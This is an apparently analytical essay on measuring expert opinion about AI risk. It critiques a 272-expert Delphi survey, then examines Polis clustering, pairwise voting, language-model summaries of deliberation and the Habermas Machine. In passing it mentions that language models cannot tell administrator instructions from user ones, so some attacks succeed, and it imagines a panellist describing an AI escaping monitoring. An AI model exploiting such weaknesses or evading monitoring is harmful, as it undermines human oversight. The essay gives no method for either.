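The intervals also give a rough idea of how much the experts disagreed. The interval for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 120 specialists answered, the standard deviation of their estimates was about 2.4 × √120, or 26 points. That is larger than the mean of 21.5%, and since nobody can answer below zero, it suggests many low answers and some very high ones. The median was therefore probably well below the mean.

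### What counted as a catastrophe

Harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches the threshold in any one of ten areas, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, a worldwide collapse of democracy or a global loss of privacy. The 21.5% is therefore an estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm in at least one area, not of a million deaths in particular. An expert who gave a high figure may have been thinking mainly about financial losses or democracy.

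The financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion. Six experts tried out the survey while thinking aloud, and they found this too low, since some of the risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. Losses between the two amounts therefore had no level, and one panellist asked which to choose. Someone who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up to a catastrophe or down to "severe".

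The new threshold also left unclear whether losses should accumulate over time. Commenters on fraud, false information and cyberattacks put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by five. One claimed that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. On this reading, a catastrophe only requires present losses to continue, so a high probability is reasonable. A panellist who pictured a single $100 billion disaster would reasonably have given a much lower probability. The published mean combines both kinds of answer, and nobody knows how many experts read the question each way.

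Some panellists also didn't know what to compare the harm with. One pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would reach the catastrophic level even if society as a whole gained. Another described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get, so whether the formula has caused deaths depends on what would have happened without it.

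Putting deaths and money on one scale also implies an exchange rate between them. At the bottom of the "substantial" level, one death is paired with a loss of $1 million. At the bottom of the "catastrophic" level, a million deaths are paired with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The top level has no upper limit, so it groups a million deaths with human extinction, and readers can't work out the chance of extinction from these results.

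The scale could not measure the risk to AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed, because none of the ten areas covered harm to an AI. The researchers left this risk out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean that it is unimportant. They still included it in their statement that all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

The probabilities of the risks can't simply be combined, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two would count the same disaster twice. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but only if the risks were independent. The researchers warned against combining the figures in the press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn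 of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

Some headings and headlines about the study left out other qualifications. Saeri and colleagues write that their probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", but a heading on their public summary page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 of the risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) adds that "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". This turns an average probability of about 20% into a share of scientists, and replaces a question about catastrophic harm with one about whether AI could have certain abilities.

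Asking about deaths and money separately would have prevented much of this confusion, especially if it had been clear whether to total the losses over five years. But it would also have lengthened a survey that already covered 24 risks, two scenarios, seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy. An organiser who cares most about catastrophe would do better to ask about fewer risks and define each outcome more precisely.

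### The scenarios and the five-year horizon

The researchers chose a five-year horizon because experts could still draw on visible trends and AI would have time to change substantially. They thought three years would tie people too closely to current systems and that 10 to 15 years would add much more uncertainty. People can also check part of the answer in 2030, at least for deaths and financial losses.

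The scenarios make that check harder. Governments and companies will very likely add some safeguards before 2030, so the business-as-usual estimates will be for a scenario that didn't happen. The other scenario is too vague to tell whether it happened. A third question, about the chance of catastrophe given whatever people actually do, would have been easier to score.

The researchers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers without meaning much to the experts. They accepted that the experts might imagine different policies, and the comments show that this happened. One panellist's list included controls on computing power, compulsory tests before release and incident reporting. Another assumed that the measures would improve safety but not affect competition between companies.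 A third objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear operators don't save money on safety.

This makes the fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities hard to interpret. The experts may have thought mitigation would work well, or they may have imagined stronger measures for the risks that worried them most. A risk that starts high also has more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say that their design can't separate this from a belief that the risk is easier to reduce. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by nearly three-fifths and the one for power centralisation by about two-fifths, which is weak evidence that the experts thought races between developers were easier to restrain. One panellist suspected that people just subtract a round number, such as 5 or 10 points.

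### Who answered the questions

To qualify as an expert, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The researchers invited people from their own database and asked them to suggest colleagues. They also advertised through professional networks and posted a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or at a colleague's suggestion, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 respondents presumably came through the networks and the form.

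Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The one in five invited experts who accepted may also be more worried than those who didn't. Among participants who named their employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine people worked at companies that develop the most advanced AI. Company staff might know more about systems the public hasn't seen, but they also have a commercial interest in the answer.

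Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. Two of its staff joined the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The bank also reviewed the design, but the researchers say it did not influence the data or the analysis. Two people could hardly have changed most of the averages.

A bigger problem is that experts rated the severity only of risks in fields they claimed to know. This kept out uninformed answers, but people often enter a field because they already think its problem is serious. Different people also rated different risks, from 34 raters for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If environmental specialists are generally more pessimistic than cybersecurity specialists, environmental harm will rank higher for that reason alone, and the intervals don't allow for this.

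One question went to all the experts, who saw the full list of 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may have been more salient to them, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. A more direct check would be to have each expert also rate two or three randomly chosen risks from outside their field. The organisers could then see whether specialists give a risk higher probabilities than other experts do.

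The researchers' comparison with forecasters provides little reassurance. They accept that their experts have no record of accurate prediction and that biases may have inflated the estimates, but they add that the results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. By that standard, an estimate of 21.5% would agree with any forecast from about 2% to 100%.

The question they cite from the forecasting site Metaculus also has different thresholds in its title, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses from AI. The threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than in the Delphi study, and the one for money is twice as high. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. The researchers attribute this to a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. That probably explains much of the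 gap, but there is another reason to expect one. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reported medians, which a few very high answers hardly affect, and the Delphi study reported means.

### What counted as consensus

Experts rated vulnerability and responsibility on five-point scales. The main paper defines consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median itself. The supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%, so it is unclear which threshold the researchers applied.

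The difference matters most for the extreme ratings. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", the experts reached consensus in 81% of cases, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". If the median is 5, at least half the answers must be 5, so the 50% condition is met almost automatically, whereas a median of 3 doesn't require half the answers to be 3. The other condition is harder to meet at 5, because only 4 and 5 lie within one point of it, while 2, 3 and 4 all lie within one point of 3. The experts probably did agree more about who was most exposed, but the size of the gap depends partly on the consensus rule.

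People can also agree on the substance but choose different ratings. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. One panellist rated governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for AI-assisted fraud, arguing that their job is to hold the responsible parties to account and that, like a judge, they are not responsible for the crimes themselves. Another panellist could accept that reasoning and still rate them "primarily responsible".

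The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity and published the average of the experts' distributions instead. This was sensible, since making each expert choose one level would have hidden their uncertainty, but an average alone can hide disagreement between experts. If eight panellists say 5% and two say 85%, the mean is 21%, a figure none of them gave, and the median is 5%. On severity, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, so the median and the range of the middle half of the answers would have been useful beside each mean. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration to resolve such disputes, although the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk barely narrowed the gap between its two groups.

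### What the language model did

Before revising their ratings, the panellists saw histograms of the previous round's answers and other people's anonymous comments. A paragraph labelled as an AI-generated summary appeared above the comments. Because the panellists could read this summary and then change their answers, the language model was acting as an AI mediator.

One summary condensed 12 comments about AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. It reported that "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations and described a split between experts who feared a rapid catastrophe and others who found the risk implausible with current systems. The word "dominates" describes the balance of opinion as well as its content. Panellists could check the summary against the original comments underneath, but those short of time may not have read them. Other researchers have tested whether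 such summaries are faithful.

The supplementary files include examples of these screens, but not the model's name, its instructions or a description of any corrections the researchers made when they checked its output. The files also don't show how far the ratings moved between rounds, so readers can't tell from the published results whether the panel converged, or in which direction. The researchers have made their data public, so someone else may be able to work this out.

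Some panellists paid attention to what they read. One raised the vulnerability of education from "minimally" to "highly" after considering other experts' comments. Another quoted the AI summary to dispute the view it reported, that AI has no goals of its own. Others said they stood by their first answers. The researchers selected these comments to illustrate the reasoning, so the comments don't show how common each response was.

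The survey also pre-filled people's earlier answers in the second and third rounds. This saved time, but it made keeping an answer easier than changing it. If the ratings change little, the pre-filled answers could be as much the reason as firm opinions.

The study had no comparison group that could show whether the summaries helped. Panellists received the summaries together with the histograms and the original comments. Any of these could have changed their minds, as could news about AI that autumn. A simple test would randomly assign half the panel to receive everything except the summary, and a larger study could add a group that receives a summary written by a person.

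If the researchers compared only final ratings, they would detect only big effects, even with a fairly large panel. With 60 specialists in each group and a standard deviation of 26 points, the two means would have to differ by more than about 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing how much each person's rating changed would probably detect smaller effects. Either test would show whether the summary influenced people, but not whether it made them more accurate.

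### Domain experts, trained forecasters or both

Saeri and colleagues chose domain experts because they thought generalists lacked the knowledge to compare 24 technical risks. The written comments partly support this view. One panellist explained that language models process all their instructions in the same way, whether these come from an administrator or a user, so protection has to come from outside safeguards and some attacks will get through. A generalist might not know this. But an expert who understands how an attack works may not know how often it will cause $100 billion of damage, and most experts get little practice at estimating that.

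Trained forecasters do get that practice, and organisers can check their record. They put the risk of catastrophe much lower than the experts did, but the tournament's resolved questions gave little reason to prefer their estimates.

A mixed panel is the better choice while neither group has earned more trust on this question. Domain experts should help to write the questions and explain the mechanisms, and both groups should then estimate the same risks. The organisers should publish each group's median separately, because a pooled average depends heavily on whom they recruit. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If each member gave their group's median, an equally split panel would average about 10%, and a panel with four concerned members for every sceptic would average about 16%.

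A mixed panel takes more time because the forecasters have to learn the subject, so the organisers would probably have to cover five or six risks instead of 24.

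## Collecting and summarising what participants say

One of the AI summaries in the 272-expert study condensed 12 comments, which a panellist could have read in a few minutes. A public consultation may bring in thousands, and someone has to shorten them before anyone can use them. There are three main ways to do this:

| | Opinion clustering (Polis) | Pairwise voting (All Our Ideas) | Language-model summary |
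|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Short statements, and votes on other people's statements | Ideas, and choices between two ideas at a time | Free text |
| Steps | Software groups people who voted alike and looks for statements that every group supports | Software works out how often each idea beats the others | A model reads the text and writes a shorter version |
| Output | A map of opinion groups, with the statements that divide and unite them | A ranking | A few paragraphs of prose |
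| Main loss | The reasons behind the votes | The reasons, and whether people like any of the ideas | Whatever the model leaves out |

### Pairwise voting

In All Our Ideas, participants repeatedly choose between two ideas and can add their own. Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy call this kind of questionnaire a wiki survey, because the people who answer it also write much of it. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) recommends the method for ideas that people broadly support but would rank differently.

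An organiser could use pairwise voting to ask which safeguards against AI risk a government should fund first. A list of 40 safeguards has 780 possible pairs, but each person needs to judge only a few of them. The ranking is relative, so the winner may still be a safeguard that most people consider inadequate. The method also favours the majority. If a fifth of the participants prefer one safeguard to all the others and everyone else likes it least, it will win only about 20% of its comparisons and probably finish near the bottom.

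Participants could also choose which of two disasters is more likely. That would rank the disasters without giving them probabilities, so nobody could calculate a Brier score from the result.

### How Polis sorts people into groups

Polis is free software that governments, campaigners and researchers have used since 2012. Participants can't reply to each other. A conversation runs like this:

1. The organiser writes some opening statements of up to 140 characters each.
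2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements, which the organiser may accept or reject.
3. The software builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and records the votes as 1, −1 or 0. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and generally leaves out people who voted fewer than seven times.
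4. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in which data vary, turns each row into a point on a flat map.
5. K-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, divides the people into two to five groups. The software chooses the number that separates them most clearly.
6. The report lists the statements typical of each group and those that all the groups tend to support.

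None of these steps involves reading the statements, so the method works in any language. The best-known example is a 2015 consultation on Uber by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that involves the public in making rules. Small and colleagues report that nearly 2,000 people took part and 100 of them submitted almost 200 statements. After moderation, 98 statements and 1,238 voters remained. The voters formed one group for Uber and one against it, but both groups wanted drivers to carry liability insurance.

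Whether a statement united people could depend on its wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but it didn't dispute that taxi services could improve. The map's two axes captured 22% and 6.2% of the variation in the votes, so the map leaves out more than 70% of it.

vTaiwan later used Polis for a consultation on AI regulation. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted online in December 2024 and that Polis found five opinion groups among them, or about 21 people per group.

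The number of groups that Polis reports is hard to interpret. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and could not reproduce the reported groups from the published votes. Polis recalculates its map as votes come in and starts each calculation from the previous result, but the published files contain only the last result. Gelauff also calculated how many groups the final votes alone would give in 112 of the conversations. This number matched the Polis report in 70 cases, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine, though neither method necessarily gives the right number.

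Polis considers only two to five groups, so it will normally divide even a panel that has no real factions. Two groups in a Polis report on AI risk are therefore weak evidence of two camps. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, also objects to the way Polis fills the gaps in the table, because it attributes opinions to people who never expressed them.

Most expert panels are too small for Polis, which Small and colleagues say needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk, for example, had only 22 participants.

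### Measuring agreement across groups

To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the estimates together. For a statement $s$, let $A_g$ be the number of people in group $g$ who agree and $V_g$ the number in that group who voted on it:

$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{V_g + 2}$$

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme figure. Suppose there are two groups, of 80 and 20 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

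| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 70 | 2 | 72 | 71/82 × 3/22 = 0.12 |
| Statement B | 50 | 13 | 63 | 51/82 × 14/22 = 0.40 |

Statement B scores more than three times as high, though nine fewer people support it. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that the method deliberately lets even one small group keep a statement it opposes from scoring highly.

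Missing votes can defeat that purpose. If nobody in the small group had seen statement A, its second factor would be 1/2 instead of 3/22, which would raise A's score to 0.43 and put it ahead of B. An organiser should therefore check how many people in each group voted on a statement before calling it common ground.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 75% of every group supports scores about 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five. A recalculation can therefore change the scores by changing the number of groups. Remesh, a similar platform, avoids this problem by using the lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product.

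A high score indicates that participants agree with a statement, not that it is accurate. Broad statements also have an advantage. Almost everyone on a risk panel could agree that AI developers should take security seriously, while a claim about how a particular system might fail would get fewer votes and more doubt.

### Which statements people see

In conversations with a steady supply of new statements, the median participant in Gelauff's data voted on only 15% of those available. Polis chooses the next statement at random, but some have a much better chance than others. The weight of a statement is

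$$\left[a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,\left(1 + 8 \times 2^{-n/5}\right)\right]^2$$

where $a$ and $p$ are the estimated shares of voters who agree and pass, $n$ is the number of votes so far, and $E$ measures how well the statement separates people on the map. The last factor gives new statements a chance. The first favours statements that people like. After ten votes, a statement with which everybody agreed has 121 times the weight of one with which everybody disagreed, if $E$ is equal.

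Passes reduce a statement's weight even more. Suppose an engineer describes an unfamiliar way for an AI system to escape monitoring, and the first five voters pass because they can't judge it. The statement then has 1/1,296 of the weight of one with the same $E$ that its first five voters supported, so the specialists who could have judged it may never see it.

Moderation can also remove such statements. Gelauff found that participants had passed on rejected statements 6.7 percentage points more often than on comparable ones in the same conversation. Some were probably unclear or off topic, but a pass doesn't show whether a statement is nonsense or makes a point that needs expertise. A software bug gave all statements equal weight between March 2025 and July 2026, so conversations in that period should have avoided the bias towards popular statements.

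For a risk panel, the organiser would do better to offer a short, fixed list of statements. In conversations where participants could realistically finish the list, the median person voted on 93% of the statements and spent no longer doing so. But a fixed list helps with unusual ideas only if the organiser has already collected them, perhaps in an earlier round of free-text responses.

### Choosing a set that represents everyone

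An organiser may want to show a minister, or the panel, just five statements. Choosing the five most popular could leave out a minority's views completely. Suppose 80 people approve of one set of statements and 20 approve of a different set. Each statement in the first set gets 80 votes, so all five chosen come from that set.

Grossi describes two alternatives. One aims for proportionality. Each person contributes 1 point for the first chosen statement they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Five statements from the larger group then score

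$$80 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15\right) \approx 182.7$$

Four from the larger group and one from the smaller group score

$$80 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) + 20 \approx 186.7$$

The second set wins, and each group gets places in proportion to its size. The other alternative is coverage, the number of people who approve of at least one chosen statement.

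Both methods choose among statements that participants have written. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Sara Fish and colleagues let a language model write new ones. The model predicts how strongly each participant would support any given statement, and writes the statement that a group of a given size would support most strongly. An algorithm uses these predictions and statements to build a final set, and matches each statement in it with an equal share of the participants.

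Fish and colleagues prove a guarantee that, when the result has five statements, applies to every group that makes up at least a fifth of the participants. If everyone in such a group rates the statements matched to them below 4 out of 5, then there is no other statement that all of them would rate 4 or higher. The same holds with any other rating in place of 4.

The proof assumes that the model performs both tasks perfectly, and the guarantee weakens as the model makes mistakes. Participants must also have written enough for the model to predict their views on statements they haven't seen. Those with unusual combinations of opinions are probably the hardest to predict, so the guarantee may be least reliable for some of the people it should protect.

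Gelauff cites one relevant experiment, a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) with a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis. This result does not show which summary would have helped them judge a risk.

Proportionality also does little to represent a lone dissenter. If 99 people share one set of views and one person holds another, the proportional score gives all five places to the majority. Coverage would give the dissenter a place, because a second statement from the majority would represent nobody new. Coverage therefore suits an organiser looking for overlooked dangers, while proportionality makes more sense for reporting what a population thinks.

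### Tests of language-model summaries

Votes on short statements leave out most of people's reasoning, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out. A language model can work from the reasoning itself. (Writing a group statement that participants will approve is a different task, since the most accurate summary may not be the most popular.)

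In an early test of AI summaries, the Polis team gave Anthropic's Claude the statements and votes from a 2018 conversation in which about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, had discussed how to improve the area (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023, *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*). Human analysts usually needed dozens of hours to write a report on a conversation.

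The first model could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so the team fed it the statements in batches and merged the results. In one summary, a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which leaves unclear what the group believed. A later version could process the entire conversation and produced clearer, more detailed answers. The team considered the summaries consistent with its own analysis but did not calculate an error rate.

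The researchers also had Claude vote on the statements as if it were a resident. Its votes were closer to those of the more progressive of the two opinion groups. This gives an organiser a reason to check whether Claude's summaries favoured that group, though it doesn't prove that they did.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a much larger test. The researchers collected 300 written opinions from people in the United States on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models produced 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view, then rated a summary on how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policymaking.

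The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which then scored summaries from 18 language models on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. The judge's scale corresponds to ratings from −1 to 7, so the gap between these averages is about 0.6 of a point on the original five-point scale. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact ranking is of little use now. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100.

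### Minority views

To test how well the summaries covered minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways. First, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Second, they used software to find opinions whose meaning was unusual compared with others of the same stance or on the same topic. The judge then scored how well each opinion was represented:

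| Minority | Question | Gap between majority and minority scores | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people's own account | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| By people's own account | AI | About 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Unusual meaning | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Unusual meaning | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Random selection, for comparison | | 0.001 to 0.002 | About 0.01 |

The random comparison shows that the difference in group size alone did not cause the gap. The two definitions picked out mostly different people. For example, someone who wrote that more data was needed on tariffs felt outnumbered, though many others had said much the same. Someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha gave an unusual answer but didn't see it as a minority view.

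A gap of 0.04 could mean that the summaries left out a few unusual opinions completely or that they covered many of them a little less well, so these gaps can't be read as omission rates. The judge's ratings also agreed imperfectly with people's, with a rank correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If the judge is worse at recognising unusual opinions than common ones, its ratings will show a gap even where the summary includes the unusual opinions. Human ratings of the minority opinions would have settled this. Summaries probably do cover minority views less well, but nobody has measured precisely how much less.

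### Order effects and invented claims

The evidence is inconsistent on whether the order of opinions affects AI summaries. The introduction to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings, but the paper's analysis shows no meaningful sensitivity to the order of the opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues, apparently the same study, as evidence that order matters. The analysis should count for more than either brief mention. An organiser can also test for order effects by running the model on the comments in several different orders and comparing the results.

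The lack of research on invented claims is a bigger gap. Small and colleagues warned in 2023 that models can fabricate details when they summarise, and that automatic checks often disagree with human readers. The 2025 study didn't measure fabrication, so a summary could be rated highly as informative and neutral even if it contained an argument that no participant had made. There is therefore no good error rate for summaries of deliberations.

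Organisers can estimate the share of invented claims in their own study's summaries by splitting some summaries into individual claims and having a person look for each one in the comments. If the checker finds no invented claims among 60, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Checking only ten claims would be nearly useless, because even if 26% of all claims were invented, a sample of ten would contain none about one time in 20.

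### When the rare comment matters most

Giving less space to a view that only one person holds can be reasonable in a summary of public opinion, but it can be a serious mistake in a risk assessment. One panellist's unfamiliar failure scenario may change everybody's estimate, while repeated descriptions of the same danger add little after the first.

Suppose 12 panellists are estimating the chance that an AI system disables a power grid. Eleven have thought only about outside attackers and say 2%. The twelfth has worked with grid software and describes a faulty automatic update that could cause the same failure, with an independent chance of 3%. If both figures are right, the total risk is

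$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.97 \approx 4.9\%$$

If the summary includes the scenario and the others find it convincing, the panel's estimate moves to about 5%. If the summary leaves it out, eleven people stay at 2%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 2.2%. The panel then looks close to consensus, and averaging the estimates can't recover the missing scenario.

Summaries should include strange scenarios, even though most will be wrong or far less likely than the people who proposed them think. A panellist can read and reject one in a couple of minutes, but the panel can't consider a scenario it never sees. Asking the model for every distinct way the harm could happen, including those only one person mentioned, should work better than asking for "the main themes", which can lead it to drop rare points. However, the studies above did not test this approach on risk scenarios.

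### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Cost | What it can catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from each claim to its source comments | Some software work, and time to follow the links | Invented or distorted claims | Small and colleagues proposed it in 2023 but did not test it |
| Raw comments beside the summary | About 3 minutes of reading for 12 comments, or 12 hours for 3,000 | Invented claims and omissions | The 272-expert study did this, with no comparison group |
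| Corrections from participants | An extra step for everyone, and some delay | Both, if the people affected reply | Research on other AI systems suggests that users can spot errors |
| A second model that checks coverage | Seconds per comment | Omissions, and perhaps some distortions | General-purpose models agree only weakly with human ratings |

(The reading times assume 60 words per comment and 240 words a minute.)

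Links from the summary to the comments take little effort to add and make invented claims easier to spot, but they don't show which comments were left out. The software should therefore also list every comment the summary doesn't cite, so that a person can read them and decide whether the omissions matter.

For an ordinary expert panel, showing the raw comments is the best choice because a summary of 12 comments on a risk barely saves any time. Panellists could read the comments first and use the summary as a reminder. This stops working in a large consultation, where nobody will read comments for 12 hours before voting.

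Participants know best whether a summary has left out their point, so the organiser could send each person the draft and ask whether it includes their argument and states it correctly. This suits a committed panel much better than a crowd, because people in a crowd are less likely to come back and answer. In the 272-expert study, 79% of participants completed all three rounds. In Gelauff's Polis data, only about 8.5% returned for a second session, although the software may have counted some returning people as new.

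A second model can check every comment against the summary and flag those that seem poorly covered. Small and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. In the 2025 study, correlations between general-purpose models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, so when such a model flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the summary covers the comments well. The second model could also miss the same things as the first. But a false alarm only means that someone reads one extra comment, so even a mediocre checker is useful for deciding which comments a person should read.

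Before the panel begins, an organiser can test how well any combination of these safeguards works by mixing, say, 20 unusual but plausible failure scenarios into a set of ordinary comments and counting how many reach the final summary. If five are missing, the estimated loss rate is 25%, though with so few scenarios the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

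## AI mediation of group discussion

Some AI mediators draft a statement for the group to endorse, rather than summarise what people wrote. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues introduced in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Science, 2024). Since then, researchers have also had language models join live discussions, prepare people for them, and take part on people's behalf.

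### How the Habermas Machine works

Participants in a Habermas Machine session never talk to each other. They answer a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the process takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements from these opinions, perhaps 32 of them.
3. A second model, called the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how much that person would agree with each candidate. The software turns these predictions into one ranking per person.
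4. The software combines the rankings with a voting rule and shows the group the leading candidates. The participants rank these themselves, which decides the winner.
5. Each participant writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The machine drafts revised statements in the light of the critiques and selects among them in the same way. Participants then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

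The third and fourth steps amount to a simulated election. Its voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. Sometimes the majorities form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For each pair of statements, the method then compares the chains of victories leading from one to the other in each direction. It rates each chain by its weakest victory and ranks the statement with the strongest chain higher.

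Rankings don't record how strongly participants feel, so no one can gain influence by exaggerating. Participants could still misreport their opinions, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that some might learn to manipulate the result.

The same paper reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part to people's approval of the statements. The reward model was small and dated, but the team had trained it on participants' own rankings, and it outperformed a large general-purpose model at the task. An organiser who simply asks a chatbot for a consensus statement is therefore not using the method the team tested.

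### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. According to Huxley's *Habermas's Machine*, 439 people in Britain took part in the comparison with human mediators. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI statement in 56% of cases, a modest advantage over the roughly 50% expected if the two kinds of statement were equally good. Participants also rated the AI statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

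The human mediators were not professionals. According to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, the researchers picked one person at random from each group of six to write the statement. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes a later experiment on disputes between buyers and sellers, in which the human mediators were again crowdworkers. Neither comparison shows how an AI mediator would do against a skilled facilitator.

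The groups were less divided after the process. Participants approved more of the revised statements than of the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort involved. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, produced similar results. The researchers found no statistical relationship between the side a statement leaned towards and the direction in which people's beliefs changed.

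To see how minority views were treated, the researchers compared the meaning of each group statement with the meanings of the individual opinions. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the critiques gave minority views more than their share. In a risk assessment, this could help a panellist restore an unusual failure scenario that the first statement had left out, though on a question of values some people would call it unfair to the majority. The analysis measured overall similarity of meaning, so it doesn't show how often a particular argument survived.

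### Approval when a question has a true answer

Nothing in the simulated election checks a statement against the world. Take the five panellists who put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40%, and suppose the machine offers them three statements:

| Statement | Panellists at 2% and 5% | Panellist at 10% | Panellists at 20% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The chance is about 5%" | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
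| "The chance is about 20%" | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| "The chance is high enough to take seriously" | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |

The vague statement beats each of the others by three votes to two, although only one panellist ranks it first. If the true chance is 20%, the group has rejected the correct answer for a statement that nobody can score for accuracy.

Suppose the organiser allows only numbers, and the candidates are 5%, 10% and 20%. If everyone prefers the figure closest to their own, 10% beats both others. The organiser could have calculated this figure without a language model, because it is the median of the original estimates.

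The election can also select a statement that contains a factual error. If four of the five panellists misremember the result of a safety test, a statement that repeats their error will probably beat one that corrects it. The reward model predicts approval from the opinions people have already written, so a statement does not score higher for containing an argument that would change their minds. The fifth panellist can point out the error in a critique, but the others may see only the revised statement.

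The example shows what the design rewards, but not how often this happens. The researchers found the statements informative in their small groups, but warn in the 2026 paper that seeking endorsement from much larger groups might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

Tessler and colleagues built the machine to combine people's opinions fairly, not to find true answers, and they deliberately set aside the quality of the opinions. They use "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, perhaps without deeply believing them. They see the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, amend or reject, and think the system's main promise is that it could make deliberation quick, fair and possible for large groups.

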